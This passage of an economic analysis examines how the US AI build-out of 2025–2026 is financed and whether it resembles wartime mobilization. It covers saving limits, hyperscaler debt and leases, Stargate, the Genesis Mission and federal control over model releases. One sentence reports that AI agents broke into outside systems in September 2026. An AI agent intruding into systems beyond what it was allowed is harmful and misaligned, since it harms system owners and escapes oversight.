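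The sales also have to come from customers outside the industry. Hyperscalers invest in AI labs that then buy computing power from them, so part of the hyperscalers' revenue depends on their own investments. Spending by ordinary companies is better evidence of demand, but it doesn't prove that AI is saving them money. Myers West told the Senate that Uber had used up its 2026 AI budget in four months, and that its chief operating officer was finding the cost harder to justify.

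Idle capacity would be evidence of a race, as it was with fiber in 2002. In October 2026 Microsoft still had more demand than it could serve, which favours the Wachters' explanation. A fall in capital spending would be harder to interpret. In the Wachters' moderate scenario, which has no further booms, AI investment eventually drops to about $440 billion a year, less than half the 2027 estimate, because companies have finished catching up with the new technology. The same drop could look like the end of a bubble, so analysts would have to check whether existing data centers were still busy and profitable.

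A more direct test is how a company reacts when a rival spends more. If it is racing, it may raise its own budget even when its orders haven't changed. But a rival's announcement can also be a sign of strong demand, which would justify more investment without a race. Economists would learn most from a case in which one company's budget rose for a reason unrelated to demand, such as a tax break or a new source of funding. If its competitors then raised their budgets although their customers wanted no more computing power than before, that would be good evidence of a race.

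## Where the money would come from

A data center uses steel, chips and labour that someone else could have used, however its owner pays for it. A country can invest only what it saves or borrows from other countries:

investment = domestic saving + net borrowing from abroad

Gross saving is the part of national income that households, companies and governments don't consume. Borrowing here includes selling shares and property to foreign investors. Banks can lend money that nobody has saved in advance. If workers and factories are idle, the extra spending raises output and saving rises with it, as happened in the United States after 1940. When the economy is near full employment, new loans mostly push up prices until somebody else buys less.

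### What 5, 10, 20 and 40 percent would take

The US economy was producing about $33 trillion a year in the third quarter of 2026. This estimate takes the second-quarter figure from FRED's *Quick Reference Tables GDP, Final Sales, Private Inventories, Consumption, and Investment* and adds a quarter's growth at the 6.2 percent annual rate in the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Second Estimate) and Corporate Profits, 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). That is slightly more than the $31.5 trillion Wachter and Wachter assumed, so a programme costing 40 percent of GDP would now need about $13.2 trillion a year.

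Private fixed investment was $6.14 trillion at an annual rate, or 18.6 percent of GDP, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Fixed Private Investment* (2026). The bureau's *Gross Saving* (2026) puts saving at $6.06 trillion, or 18.4 percent. Government investment in roads, schools and weapons added about 3.6 percent of GDP in 2025. Total investment was about 22 percent of GDP, nearly 4 points more than Americans saved. Money from abroad covered most of that gap, and measurement errors account for some of it.

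The table starts from the $755 billion the five big firms are spending in 2026, which is 2.3 percent of the updated GDP. The consumption column assumes households cut their consumption enough to pay for the whole increase. The last two columns assume instead that all economic growth goes to AI while spending on everything else stays flat. Growth was 2.1 percent in 2025 and an annualized 4.3 percent in the third quarter of 2026.

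| AI spending, % of GDP | $ trillion a year | % of US gross saving | Fall in household consumption, % | Years needed at 2.1% growth | Years needed at 4.3% growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.6 | 27 | 4 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 10 | 3.3 | 54 | 11 | 4.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 | 6.6 | 109 | 26 | 9.6 | 4.8 |
| 40 | 13.2 | 217 | 55 | 23.5 | 11.6 |

Market economies have managed something like the first row of the table before. *Financing the AI boom*, a BIS bulletin (Aldasoro, Doerr and Rees, 2026), compares the AI boom with earlier ones. Commercial property investment in Japan between 1984 and 1991 and mining investment in Australia between 2005 and 2012 each rose by more than 5 percent of GDP. Neither country was at war and neither government ordered the spending, but both booms took about seven years.

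Raising AI spending to 10 percent of GDP would take another 7.7 points. Stopping all American housebuilding would free up 3.9 points, according to 2025 figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis (2026). Companies could free up all 7.7 points by cutting other private investment almost in half. That would be painful, but it has a wartime precedent, since real private investment fell by 69 percent after 1941.

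A programme costing 20 percent of GDP would exceed all US private fixed investment, and it would also exceed all US saving. For a programme costing 40 percent, redirecting all private fixed investment and all federal purchases, including military ones, to AI would supply only 25 percent of GDP. Households would have to supply the other 15 points by cutting their consumption by more than a fifth.

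Redirecting all that investment would also leave nothing to replace what wears out. Depreciation equaled 16.5 percent of GDP in 2025. The Bureau of Economic Analysis's *Net saving* (2026) puts the saving left after depreciation at only $139 billion that year, less than half a percent of GDP. If depreciation kept pace with GDP after that, net saving grew to roughly $600 billion a year by the third quarter of 2026, still less than the five firms' capital spending. A country can put off replacing roofs and trucks for a few years, but it has to replace AI chips sooner if it wants to stay in the race.

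Borrowing from abroad has a limit too, because other countries would have to consume or invest less, and many of them also want data centers. If the United States borrowed another 10 percent of its GDP, other countries would have to send it goods worth about 4 percent of their combined GDP.

Growth is the least painful source. If the economy grew by 15 percent a year, the middle of the range Amodei gave, growth alone could pay for a programme costing 40 percent of GDP in three and a half years. Self-expanding robot industries could do the same. At ordinary growth rates, paying for the programme this way would take more than a decade, and households would get nothing from that growth in the meantime.

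### How companies pay for data centers

Companies usually start with operating cash flow, the money left from sales after paying day-to-day costs. They can spend it without a lender's approval. According to the BIS bulletin, the big technology firms had historically carried much less debt than other companies because they were so profitable.

Fitzgerald reports that Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta spent $210 billion on capex in the third quarter of 2026, 84 percent more than a year earlier. Free cash flow, the cash left after capex, was negative at all of them except Microsoft. Google was short by $9.1 billion, partly because it also paid a European fine and bought inventory for its chip business. Over the full year to September, the four companies' combined cash flow still exceeded their capex by $62 billion, but they also need cash for other things, such as dividends and stakes in AI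 labs.

Bonds are the next source of money. The five hyperscalers will more than double their AI-related bond sales in 2026, to over $305 billion, according to Bank of England estimates in Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026). That equals about 40 percent of their capital spending and around 8 percent of all bonds sold by companies with strong credit ratings. Including chipmakers and data-center operators, the industry is borrowing more than the British government.

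Companies can also rent data centers that somebody else has borrowed to build. Van Nieuwerburgh describes how Meta did this with Hyperion, a two-gigawatt project costing about $30 billion:

1. Meta owned the whole project at first, then sold 80 percent of it to Blue Owl, an investment firm, for about $2.5 billion.
2. Their joint venture borrowed $27 billion in October 2025, so debt paid for 90 percent of the project. Meta's own debt was only 25 percent of its assets at book value.
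3. Meta will rent the site from 2029 on up to five leases of four years each.
4. If Meta leaves early and the site sells for less than an agreed minimum, Meta has to pay the difference.

Lenders are therefore relying on Meta's promise, much as if they had lent to Meta directly. But American accounting rules let Meta keep both the future rent and the guarantee off its balance sheet for now, even though it will certainly have to pay one or the other. The joint venture pays 6.58 percent interest, at least a percentage point more than Meta would have paid by borrowing directly, which adds over $5 billion to the cost. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks Meta accepts the extra cost because investors value it as a software company, and visible debt would hurt its share price.

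Deals like this mean that capex figures miss part of the build-out. The credit rating agency Moody's found that the hyperscalers had promised about $970 billion in lease payments, of which $660 billion was not on their balance sheets. The Bank of England, using a broader count, found that their debts and off-balance-sheet commitments exceed $4 trillion, or 12 percent of US GDP. The companies will pay these sums over many years, so the totals aren't comparable with annual spending, but the commitments make their plans harder to reverse. Google alone had $924 billion in future purchase commitments at the end of September, and another $152 billion in other obligations, including leases that hadn't started.

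Money could also come from private credit, which is lending by specialized funds that negotiate loans directly with borrowers and usually hold them until they are repaid. These loans suit data centers that are too risky or unusual for a bank. According to the BIS bulletin, such funds had lent AI companies over $200 billion by the start of 2026. That was almost 8 percent of the funds' total lending, up from less than 1 percent about a decade earlier. The bulletin's forecast was that these loans to AI companies would reach $300–600 billion by 2030.

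Forecasts of this kind have become outdated quickly. According to Van Nieuwerburgh, Morgan Stanley expected in 2025 that about $200 billion of corporate debt would help pay for the hyperscalers' data centers over four years, but the hyperscalers are selling more bonds than that in 2026 alone. The BIS bulletin cited forecasts that annual data-center spending in the United States would rise by $100–225 billion over five years, while the five firms' worldwide capex is rising by more than $370 billion in one year.

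If private lenders refused to take more risk, a government could guarantee AI companies' loans. The companies could then borrow almost as cheaply as the government, and taxpayers would cover the losses if the projects failed. State and local governments already help on a smaller scale, mainly by exempting data-center equipment from sales tax. A federal guarantee could bring in investors who wouldn't otherwise lend to AI companies, but it wouldn't increase the total savings available to lend.

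Most of the 2026 spending still comes from operating cash flow, and bonds and leases pay for a fast-growing part. The next table compares each source with the first-year cost of a much larger programme.

| Source | Amount, $ trillion | % of a 10% programme | % of a 40% programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five firms' operating cash flow, 2026 | about 0.8 | 24 | 6 |
| Hyperscalers' AI-related bonds, 2026 | 0.3 | 9 | 2 |
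| All bonds from highly rated companies, 2026 | about 3.8 | 116 | 29 |
| Everything private credit funds manage | 2.2 | 67 | 17 |

The third row follows from the Bank of England's estimate that $305 billion is about 8 percent of the total. A 10 percent programme looks just about possible. After using their cash flow, the companies would have to sell $2.5 trillion of bonds, about two-thirds as much as all highly rated companies now sell in a year. But even if AI companies spent all their cash flow, borrowed every dollar that highly rated companies now borrow worldwide and emptied every private credit fund, they would have only $6.8 trillion. That is about half of what a 40 percent programme would cost in one year, and they couldn't empty the funds again the next year.

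### Why central banks are worried

In January 2026 the BIS bulletin called the risks from the boom moderate. By November the Bank of England was more concerned. Its *Financial Stability Report* (2026) describes AI financing as "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". If an AI lab couldn't pay for its computing power, the hyperscaler that supplied it could lose both a customer and its stake in the lab, and the hyperscaler's lenders might not know how much they stood to lose.

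The BIS bulletin also found that private credit funds charge AI companies 6.2 percentage points above a benchmark interest rate and other borrowers 6.1 points, so they seem to consider AI companies about as risky as other borrowers. Shareholders, meanwhile, have paid prices that only enormous profits could justify. The bulletin concludes that either the lenders or the shareholders may be wrong. Both could also be right, because lenders receive the same interest however much the borrower earns. A company with a small chance of huge profits can be an ordinary risk for its lenders and still have very expensive shares.

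Neither institution predicted a crash. Van Nieuwerburgh thinks it is too early to say that AI threatens the financial system, and the Bank of England found that the market swings of autumn 2026 did little damage outside the technology sector. But private lenders can stop lending within days, and they are most likely to stop when AI companies have the most debt to refinance.

### What AI spending has displaced so far

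If AI were already crowding out other investment, spending on ordinary machinery and buildings should be weak. It was in 2025. Between the last quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis, investment changed as follows, in dollars:

| Type of investment | Change over the year, % |
|---|---|
| Computers and other information-processing equipment | +32 |
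| All other equipment | +3 |
| Business buildings and other structures | −4 |
| Housing | −1 |

Higher prices explain the whole 3 percent rise in spending on other equipment, so companies bought roughly the same quantity as a year earlier. But AI wasn't the only possible cause. New tariffs hurt growth that year, and high interest rates had been holding back housebuilding since before the AI boom.

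Other investment has since recovered somewhat. Private fixed investment rose by $545 billion, at an annual rate, between the third quarters of 2025 and 2026. The four companies that Fitzgerald tracks raised their spending by about $384 billion on the same basis. If 70 percent of that was in the United States, as Epoch AI assumed for networking equipment, the four companies account for about half of the total increase. All other private investment grew by about 5 percent, slightly less than GDP did before adjusting for inflation, and some of that was AI spending by smaller companies. AI accounts for a large share of the growth in investment, but companies aren't yet cutting other investment to make room for it.

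AI would normally displace other borrowers by pushing up interest rates. The Bank of England thinks AI's demand for capital "may be contributing" to higher real interest rates around the world. Government bond yields are near their highest in almost two decades in several rich countries, but the Bank attributes most of that rise to other causes, including worries about government debt and expensive energy because of the conflict in the Middle East. American inflation is also high enough to keep rates up on its own. *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (Brown, 2026) reports that consumer prices rose by 3.8 percent in the year to October.

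Memory chips are the clearest case of displacement. Data centers and phones compete for the output of the same few manufacturers, so the tripling of memory prices has affected ordinary buyers too. Someone who keeps an old laptop because a new one costs too much is giving up consumption for AI, even without rationing. AI's effect on energy costs is harder to judge because the conflict in the Middle East has raised them at the same time. Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt data center draws as much electricity as 150,000 to 200,000 American homes, and it does so day and night, which must put pressure on local grids.

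None of this has made Americans save more. Gross saving stayed between 16.7 and 18.1 percent of national income from 2021 to 2025, with no upward trend, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *Gross saving as a percentage of gross national income* (2026). Households saved 4.1 percent of their disposable income in October 2026. In the war, by contrast, household consumption's share of output fell by about 24 percentage points.

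### Why imported chips add so little to growth

Van Nieuwerburgh estimates that a 200-megawatt AI data center costs $8.2 billion. The building takes $2.2 billion, power connections $0.4 billion, and the computers and networking equipment $5.6 billion. If a company builds one in Texas and imports all the computers and networking equipment, US investment rises by $8.2 billion and imports by $5.6 billion. GDP therefore rises by only $2.6 billion, the roughly one-third of the spending that goes to American workers and suppliers.

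This is why estimates of the boom's effect on growth differ so much. Van Nieuwerburgh writes that AI accounted for essentially all US growth in the last quarter of 2025. Information-processing equipment added 0.66 percentage points to growth that quarter, when the economy grew at an annual rate of 0.7 percent, according to the March 2026 estimate. But the 0.66 points include imported servers, so the domestic contribution was smaller, though the equipment figures alone don't show by how much. The BIS bulletin attributes 0.4 points of growth a year since 2022 to data centers and chip factories, with the same caution.

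A similar gap appeared in the third quarter of 2026. American households and companies increased their real spending on consumption and fixed investment at an annual rate of 5.8 percent, but GDP grew by only 4.3 percent. Rising imports accounted for some of the difference.

Imports make a large build-up easier in one way, because workers in Taiwan and Mexico make the servers while Americans carry on with other jobs. But the United States still has to pay for them, either by exporting more goods it could have used at home or by borrowing more from abroad. A programme costing 10 percent of GDP with two-thirds of its equipment from abroad would need imports worth nearly 7 percent of GDP. Total US goods imports in 2025 were worth about 11 percent of GDP.

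### What happened when AI shares fell

Investors became much less confident in autumn 2026. On 5 November the Nasdaq Composite, an index with many technology companies, fell 5.5 percent to about 12 percent below its October record, as The Next Web reported in *AI stocks suffer their biggest sell-off in months*. Later that month, companies in the index lost more than $4 trillion of market value in one week, according to Morningstar, though prices then partly recovered. An index of chipmakers lost a quarter of its value over October and November.

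A fall in share prices can make funding harder to get, even though it doesn't destroy any factories or reduce the year's saving. Labs that raise money by selling shares have to give up a larger stake for each dollar, and lenders may doubt borrowers' future profits. Hyperscalers are less exposed because they pay for most of their capital spending with cash flow and debt.

There's no sign yet that the four companies have cut their plans, but they last gave forecasts in late October, before the worst of the fall. At that point they still planned to spend more in 2027. Microsoft had lowered its 2026 figure by $5 billion, but because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity, not because it was short of money. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, acknowledged that spreading the investment over 25 years would be more convenient, but told investors "we can fund this plan". On 26 November,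 after the fall, the Bank of England still expected AI companies to need more financing in 2027. The four companies' next quarterly results, due early in 2027, will be a better test of whether they are cutting back.

### How much revenue a 10 percent share would need

AI companies can keep borrowing only if their customers eventually pay. Anthropic, one of the fastest-growing companies, shows both how quickly revenue can rise and how much more the industry would need. Its revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $1.4 billion a year earlier, according to a securities filing described in Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (November 2026). But quarterly growth slowed from about 144 percent to 47 percent. The company made an operating loss of $567 million, mainly, it said, because it had to rent computing power on expensive short-term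 contracts. (Its net loss was much larger, at $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on notes that investors can convert into shares.)

Anthropic has also promised to spend about $895 billion, mostly on computing. That is 13 years of revenue at its third-quarter rate. If revenue grew by 47 percent a quarter for one more year, it would reach an annual rate of about $320 billion, and the commitments would equal less than three years of revenue. If growth stopped, Anthropic couldn't pay. Its suppliers have borrowed to build data centers partly because they expect customers like Anthropic to keep growing.

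By the earlier break-even calculation, a steady industry-wide programme has to earn about 1.2 times its annual capex after running costs. If capex were 10 percent of GDP, that would be 12 percent of GDP, or about $4 trillion a year. If electricity, staff and other running costs took a quarter of sales, customers would have to pay $5.3 trillion a year.

Four trillion dollars is 58 times Anthropic's revenue at its third-quarter rate, and about a fifth to a quarter of what all American workers earn. AI companies also sell abroad, and the sum is a smaller share of world output, between 3 and 4 percent. Goldman Sachs' central estimate of the extra capital revenue is $8 trillion, which would cover less than two and a half years of spending at the 10 percent level.

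Supporters of the race argument can reply that revenue is growing very fast. If its revenue grew 47 percent a quarter, Anthropic alone would reach $4 trillion a year in a little over two and a half years. If its revenue doubled every year, it would take almost six. Such growth can't last, and it has already slowed, but after a company has grown twelvefold in a year, it would be unwise to rule out several trillion dollars of industry revenue by the early 2030s. Companies also don't need all the money at once. After one year of spending at 10 percent of GDP, the new equipment would have to earn only about $1 trillion a year.

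Investors might even lend before the revenue arrives if they were convinced that AI would soon make the economy grow much faster. A debt of 40 percent of GDP would shrink to 10 percent, before interest, if the economy quadrupled. But people who expect to be several times richer in ten years have less reason to save now, so borrowers would have to offer them higher interest. Governments would also have to pay higher rates on their already large debts. Expected growth could allow AI spending well above 3 percent of GDP, but private investors would then be betting close to a year's national saving on growth that hadn't yet happened.

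## What the US government has done since 2025

Private investors couldn't pay for a build-up costing 40 percent of GDP, so the federal government would have to supply much of the money or take command of the resources. Four signs would show that it had started:

- Congress appropriates large new sums.
- Officials order suppliers to serve AI projects first.
- The government decides what companies produce.
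- It raises special taxes or borrows heavily to pay for the effort.

Between January 2025 and late 2026, the US government often described AI in wartime language. It removed obstacles for companies that wanted to build but appropriated very little new money, and it used its strongest powers to restrict AI models.

### Who is paying for Stargate

Donald Trump announced Stargate, a plan to build data centers in the United States, at the White House on 21 January 2025. The money was to come from OpenAI, the Japanese investor SoftBank, the software company Oracle and MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, rather than from the US government. They promised to start with $100 billion and invest up to $500 billion over four years. Trump offered to declare emergencies so that they could build power plants quickly.

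The full amount promised is $125 billion a year, none of it federal money. That is about 0.4 percent of GDP, the same share the Manhattan Project took at its peak.

By late 2026, OpenAI had been using the first buildings at Abilene, Texas, for about a year, and other sites were under construction. The Abilene campus tops a list of active Texas data-center projects worth almost $90 billion (Industrial Info Resources, *Abilene's Stargate Project Campus Leads Texas' $89.5 Billion*). Construction is well under way at Stargate Frontier, another Texas campus. Its power supplier received a permit in November for 620 gas engines with a capacity of about 2.6 gigawatts (Thomas, 2026, *Texas Clears the Way*). In August, OpenAI leased a 10-gigawatt campus from a SoftBank company (Deutscher, 2026, *OpenAI leases 10-gigawatt AI data center campus from SoftBank’s SB Energy*).

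It's hard to tell how much of the $500 billion has been spent, because different companies own different parts of the project. Vantage Data Centers is building Frontier for OpenAI, and VoltaGrid will run the gas engines. In New Mexico, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate New Mexico*. In July 2026, ServerNews' *Stargate* reported that the project faced serious risks and its organizers still had to prove they could turn the plan into working infrastructure.

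The project also has to wait for ordinary permits. Texas paused approvals of gas plants for data centers for two months in autumn 2026. During the Second World War, a state agency could hardly have held up a top-priority weapons plant for that long.

### Permits, federal land and Intel

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, *Winning the Race*, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. It contains more than 90 recommendations to federal agencies, such as shortening environmental reviews, opening federal land to data centers and expanding the electricity grid. The plan can't appropriate money, and most of its recommendations would make building easier for companies that already wanted to build.

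One recommendation does resemble preparation for war. The White House wanted the Pentagon to sign agreements with cloud companies that would put the military ahead of other customers for computing power, but only during a national emergency.

On the day he released the plan, Trump signed an order to speed up federal permits for large data centers, including any that would cost at least $500 million or draw more than 100 megawatts. The order also told the Commerce Department to set up financial support, which could include grants, loans, loan guarantees and tax incentives. The next day the Energy Department chose four of its sites for AI data centers. One was Oak Ridge in Tennessee, which the Army built for the Manhattan Project. This time private developers were expected to pay for the construction.

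The government has gone further in electricity. Since May 2025 the Energy Department has used emergency powers to keep open several old power plants that their owners had planned to close. These orders give the state control over output, but they keep existing plants running and don't build new ones. For 2027 the department also asked for $3.5 billion to upgrade and expand power plants that can run around the clock. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Energy and Water Development* (2026), the department hoped to keep about 9 gigawatts of capacity from closing and add another 9 to 13 gigawatts through upgrades and new plants. The House Appropriations Committee left the $3.5 billion out of its bill.

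In August 2025 the government took a stake of almost 10 percent in the chipmaker Intel for $8.9 billion. It used $5.7 billion of grants it had already awarded to Intel and $3.2 billion from an existing programme for secure military chips, so the purchase involved no new money. The government took no seat on Intel's board and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. As a passive shareholder, it can't tell Intel what to make, as the War Production Board could tell factories during the Second World War.

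The largest federal contribution may be a tax break that isn't specific to AI. The tax and spending law of July 2025 lets companies deduct the whole cost of new equipment in the year they start using it. Without this break, they would deduct only about a fifth of the cost of servers that year. At the 21 percent corporate tax rate, a profitable company that buys $10 billion of servers can therefore put off about $1.7 billion of tax.

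The five largest companies could defer around $60 billion of tax on their 2026 purchases, assuming that 70 percent of their capital spending is in the United States, two-thirds of that goes on equipment, and they have enough taxable profit. They would pay most of the deferred tax over the next few years, so the tax break is really worth much less than $60 billion. The Treasury is in effect lending money to companies that invest, whereas during the war it tripled federal receipts as a share of GDP.

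### OpenAI's idea of a federal guarantee

In November 2025 OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, suggested that the government could guarantee borrowing for AI infrastructure. Critics attacked the idea online, and Friar soon restated it as a general call for the private sector and government to play their parts, according to Brookings' *OpenAI floats federal support for AI infrastructure* (2025). David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, ruled out a federal bailout. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said the company didn't want guarantees for its data centers.

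A guarantee would have been modest by wartime standards, but it could have become expensive. If the government had guaranteed half of the $500 billion promised for Stargate, taxpayers would have backed debts equal to about 0.8 percent of GDP. The quick retreat suggests that even a guarantee was politically difficult while companies could still raise money privately. It is weaker evidence of what would happen in a crisis, when refusing to help might bring down lenders as well as AI companies.

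Brookings compares the proposal with federal support for the transcontinental railroad. Under the Pacific Railway Act of 1862, the government gave railroad companies alternating sections of land along their routes and lent them money for 30 years at low interest. The companies then sold private bonds backed by the same assets. Brookings says the railroads kept the rewards while the public took the risk. After decades of complaints about unfair prices, Congress created a regulator in 1887.

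Cheap federal credit helped companies build a national railroad network, which shows that Washington can support a private build-out without taking it over. But Congress passed the act during the Civil War, and spending on the railroads averaged only a little over 2 percent of GDP a year in the two decades after 1870, far below a wartime share.

### The Genesis Mission's wartime language and peacetime budget

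The Genesis Mission is the federal AI programme most openly described in wartime terms. Trump's executive order of November 2025 called it "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Energy Department is to connect its supercomputers, laboratories and scientific data in one platform and use AI to double the productivity of American research within a decade.

IFP, a Washington think tank, points out that the Manhattan Project had one goal and the Genesis Mission has 26. These include speeding up fusion energy, predicting water supplies, cleaning up nuclear waste and digitizing old nuclear records, but none is to build AGI before China does. Many grew out of projects the national laboratories were already running, so the mission is closer to a reorganization of federal science than a crash programme.

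The table shows the main sums. They overlap, so they shouldn't be added together.

| Money | Amount | Where it comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Awards for the platform, December 2025 | $320 million | Mostly existing Energy Department budgets |
| Call for research teams | $293 million | Mostly existing Energy Department budgets |
| Tax and spending law of July 2025 | $265 million | New money from Congress |
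| Other agencies' commitments, July 2026 | More than $5 billion | Agencies including NASA and the National Science Foundation |
| Industry commitments | $2.5 billion | Computing time, access to models and other help |
| Request for AI supercomputers in 2027 | $1.2 billion | Unspent money from a 2021 infrastructure law |

*White House steers $5 billion toward AI research* (Stan, 2026) reported that federal agencies had committed the $5 billion across 278 projects. According to *U.S. pledges $5 billion to boost AI in government-backed scientific research* (Kovac, 2026), the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told Congress that the money would come from the agencies themselves, and total federal research funding was set to fall in 2027. Wartime governments also took money from other programmes, but this money is only being moved within the research budget. The amount is also small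 compared with private spending, since the five largest technology companies spend $5 billion on capital investment in about two and a half days.

The 2027 budget request follows the same pattern. The Department of Energy's *Budget in Brief* (2026) proposes $1.2 billion for a new Office of Artificial Intelligence and Quantum, which would pay for several AI supercomputers at the Argonne and Oak Ridge laboratories. The request would also cut the Office of Science, which funds much of the basic research that AI is supposed to speed up, by 13 percent, from $8.25 billion to $7.14 billion. The cut is almost as large as the new spending, so the department's total science budget would rise by only $99 million, or 1 percent. Spending on nuclear weapons would rise by $7.1 billion, almost six times the amount for the AI office.

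The Energy Department's chief of staff, Carl Coe, said in April that "we need a lot more" funding for the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *Energy needs ‘a lot more’ funding to reach Genesis Mission goals* (2026). He couldn't say exactly how much more, which would make it hard for Congress to approve a large sum even if it wanted to.

### What Congress enacted

Congress has so far enacted very little funding specifically for the Genesis Mission. The law passed in July 2025, before the mission existed, gave the Energy Department $150 million for civilian work on AI in science and $115 million for the agency that runs the nuclear weapons programme. In January 2026 Congress gave the department's Office of Science its ordinary annual budget of $8.25 billion, and the department has used some of it for the mission.

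Both chambers of Congress rejected the $1.2 billion request for the Genesis Mission for 2027, according to *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding* (Wilkinson, 2026). The House committee had left the money out of its bill in April and reversed some of the cuts to science. On 12 November the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026) released an energy bill that would allow up to about $468 million for the mission across three offices. As of late November neither bill was law, and a stopgap measure kept the Energy Department at 2026 funding levels until 11 December.

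Darío Gil, who directs the mission, told Wilkinson that funding was limiting the mission and described it as "a decade-long endeavor" that couldn't reach its full scale without Congress. In October the department announced $159 million for a second phase of projects and $96 million for researchers early in their careers, according to *Energy debuts new Genesis Mission, quantum computing initiatives* (Graham, 2026).

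Congress does not necessarily oppose public spending on AI. IFP notes that AI at the national laboratories has had support from both parties, and that the Biden administration proposed a similar programme to the Genesis Mission, but it never got past planning. Lawmakers may see little reason to buy a few supercomputers when companies are buying so many. But the Genesis Mission only shows how Congress treats AI without a shock. A serious shock could change that quickly, as the Korean War changed its approach to defense spending.

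### Control over AI models in 2026

Federal control became much more forceful in June 2026, but over AI models rather than factories. According to Lawfare's October 2026 analysis *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, a June executive order called for a voluntary arrangement giving the government access to top models up to 30 days before release. The order stated that it didn't create a licensing requirement, but on 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which didn't return until 1 July. OpenAI also limited the first release of its GPT-5.6 model at the government's request.

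These measures come closer to command than anything the government did for AI in 2025. Officials took a leading company's best products off the market for 19 days without a war or a new law. But an order like this doesn't redirect the chips that run a model to another use. In 1942, by contrast, the government stopped civilian car production so that the factories could make weapons.

The effect on the race is probably small so far. If the government held every American model back for 30 days, the delay would use up about a third of the roughly three-month American lead over the best Chinese downloadable model. The companies could still use their models internally during the wait, including for AI research, so the delay would reduce their sales more than it would slow their progress. Early access could even help the United States compete by letting its military and intelligence agencies see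 new abilities first. But if customers expected more sudden withdrawals, investors might become less willing to pay for data centers.

In late September 2026, after AI agents had broken into outside systems, the heads of several AI companies signed a voluntary accord with Trump to police themselves. The next week Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. Trump said it would keep the United States the world leader in AI, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Clayton said it would also prevent overregulation, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House AI Task Force Will Prevent 'Overregulation'* (2026).

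So far the task force has mainly dealt with safety. At its first official meeting, on 15 October, it adopted a charter that gave it 120 days, until about 12 February 2027, to work out how the government should handle the technology. It commissioned a report on three kinds of risk: attacks on computer systems and critical infrastructure, biological and other dual-use dangers, and loss of control over models (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). It is also building a system for labs to report hacks and other incidents. According to a White House account of the meeting, members didn't discuss any new laws or rules.

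The government wants companies to build data centers faster, and it also wants some say over what they release. These aims are compatible, since in the 1940s the government wanted both more bombs and tight control over them. Neither aim requires a large federal budget as long as companies pay for the chips. A task force that asked Congress in February for $100 billion, or ordered suppliers to put AI projects first, would be a much clearer sign of mobilization than one that proposed incident reports.

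### What an AI Manhattan Project would cost

The original Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion in total, and even at its peak it took only about a hundredth of what the United States was spending on the war. Its high priority set it apart. Its AAA rating put its orders ahead of almost everyone else's, and its managers could get scarce materials and skilled people that other war programmes also wanted.

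The same share of GDP in late 2026 would be more than a hundred times the Genesis funding request that Congress rejected. The comparison in Trump's order is therefore much closer to the mission's language than to its budget.

Berg and Ho asked in July 2025 what a project on this scale could achieve if the government also pooled the private sector's AI chips. They assumed spending of $244 billion a year for three years, the share of GDP that NASA received at the height of the Apollo programme. Eighty percent would go on computing hardware. Each dollar of hardware would buy 2.2 × 10¹⁰ operations a second in the first year and 30 percent more in each later year. The project would then train one model for 100 days, or 8.64 million seconds, using 40 percent of the chips' capacity and a less precise number format that doubles their speed:

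0.8 × (1 + 1.3 + 1.3²) × 244 × 10⁹ × 2.2 × 10¹⁰ × 8.64 × 10⁶ × 0.4 × 2 ≈ 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations

Berg and Ho based their second estimate on the chips that American companies were likely to buy anyway. By the end of 2027, these would be equivalent to about 27 million of Nvidia's H100 chips, and using all of them for 100 days would give 3 × 10²⁹ operations. They settled on a figure in between, 2 × 10²⁹. That is about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4, and 500 times as much as the largest training run had used at the time.

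Electricity would be a smaller obstacle than chips. Berg and Ho calculated that the cluster would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City's average consumption, and that the power plants might cost only $8 billion. The government could get the plants sooner by using the Defense Production Act, which lets it put its orders ahead of other customers'. Officials invoked the act more than 100 times during the COVID pandemic. The $8 billion estimate now looks low, given the long waits for gas turbines, but even several times that amount would be a small part of the total cost.

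Company plans have since matched much of the national project that Berg and Ho described. The campus that OpenAI leased in August 2026 would have more power than their project if SoftBank builds all of it. Epoch AI expects the New Mexico site alone to hold the equivalent of 5.1 million H100s by the end of 2028, almost a fifth of the number in the national project. The five largest companies' capital spending in 2026, $755 billion, is slightly more than the $732 billion that the project would spend in three years, although some of the companies' spending is on foreign sites and things other than AI.

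Yet this money hasn't produced a training run anywhere near 2 × 10²⁹ operations. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models took less than a two-thousandth of that. A national project could pool all the companies' chips, which Berg and Ho estimate would by itself give the largest project four to five times as much computing power. The project would still need time to test methods at each scale before attempting a much larger run, and a conflict over Taiwan could cut off the supply of chips when the government most wanted them.

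An AI project could therefore be urgent without a large increase in spending. A president who pooled the labs' chips, moved their best researchers to one site and gave the project first claim on turbines would meet the wartime tests of priority and command. If the project used chips that companies had already bought, AI spending might hardly change as a share of GDP. By contrast, AI companies have spent a larger share of GDP since 2025 than Apollo ever did, without a government ordering them to. People who predict a Manhattan Project for AI could be right even if AI spending stays below 5 percent of GDP.

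## What China could mobilize

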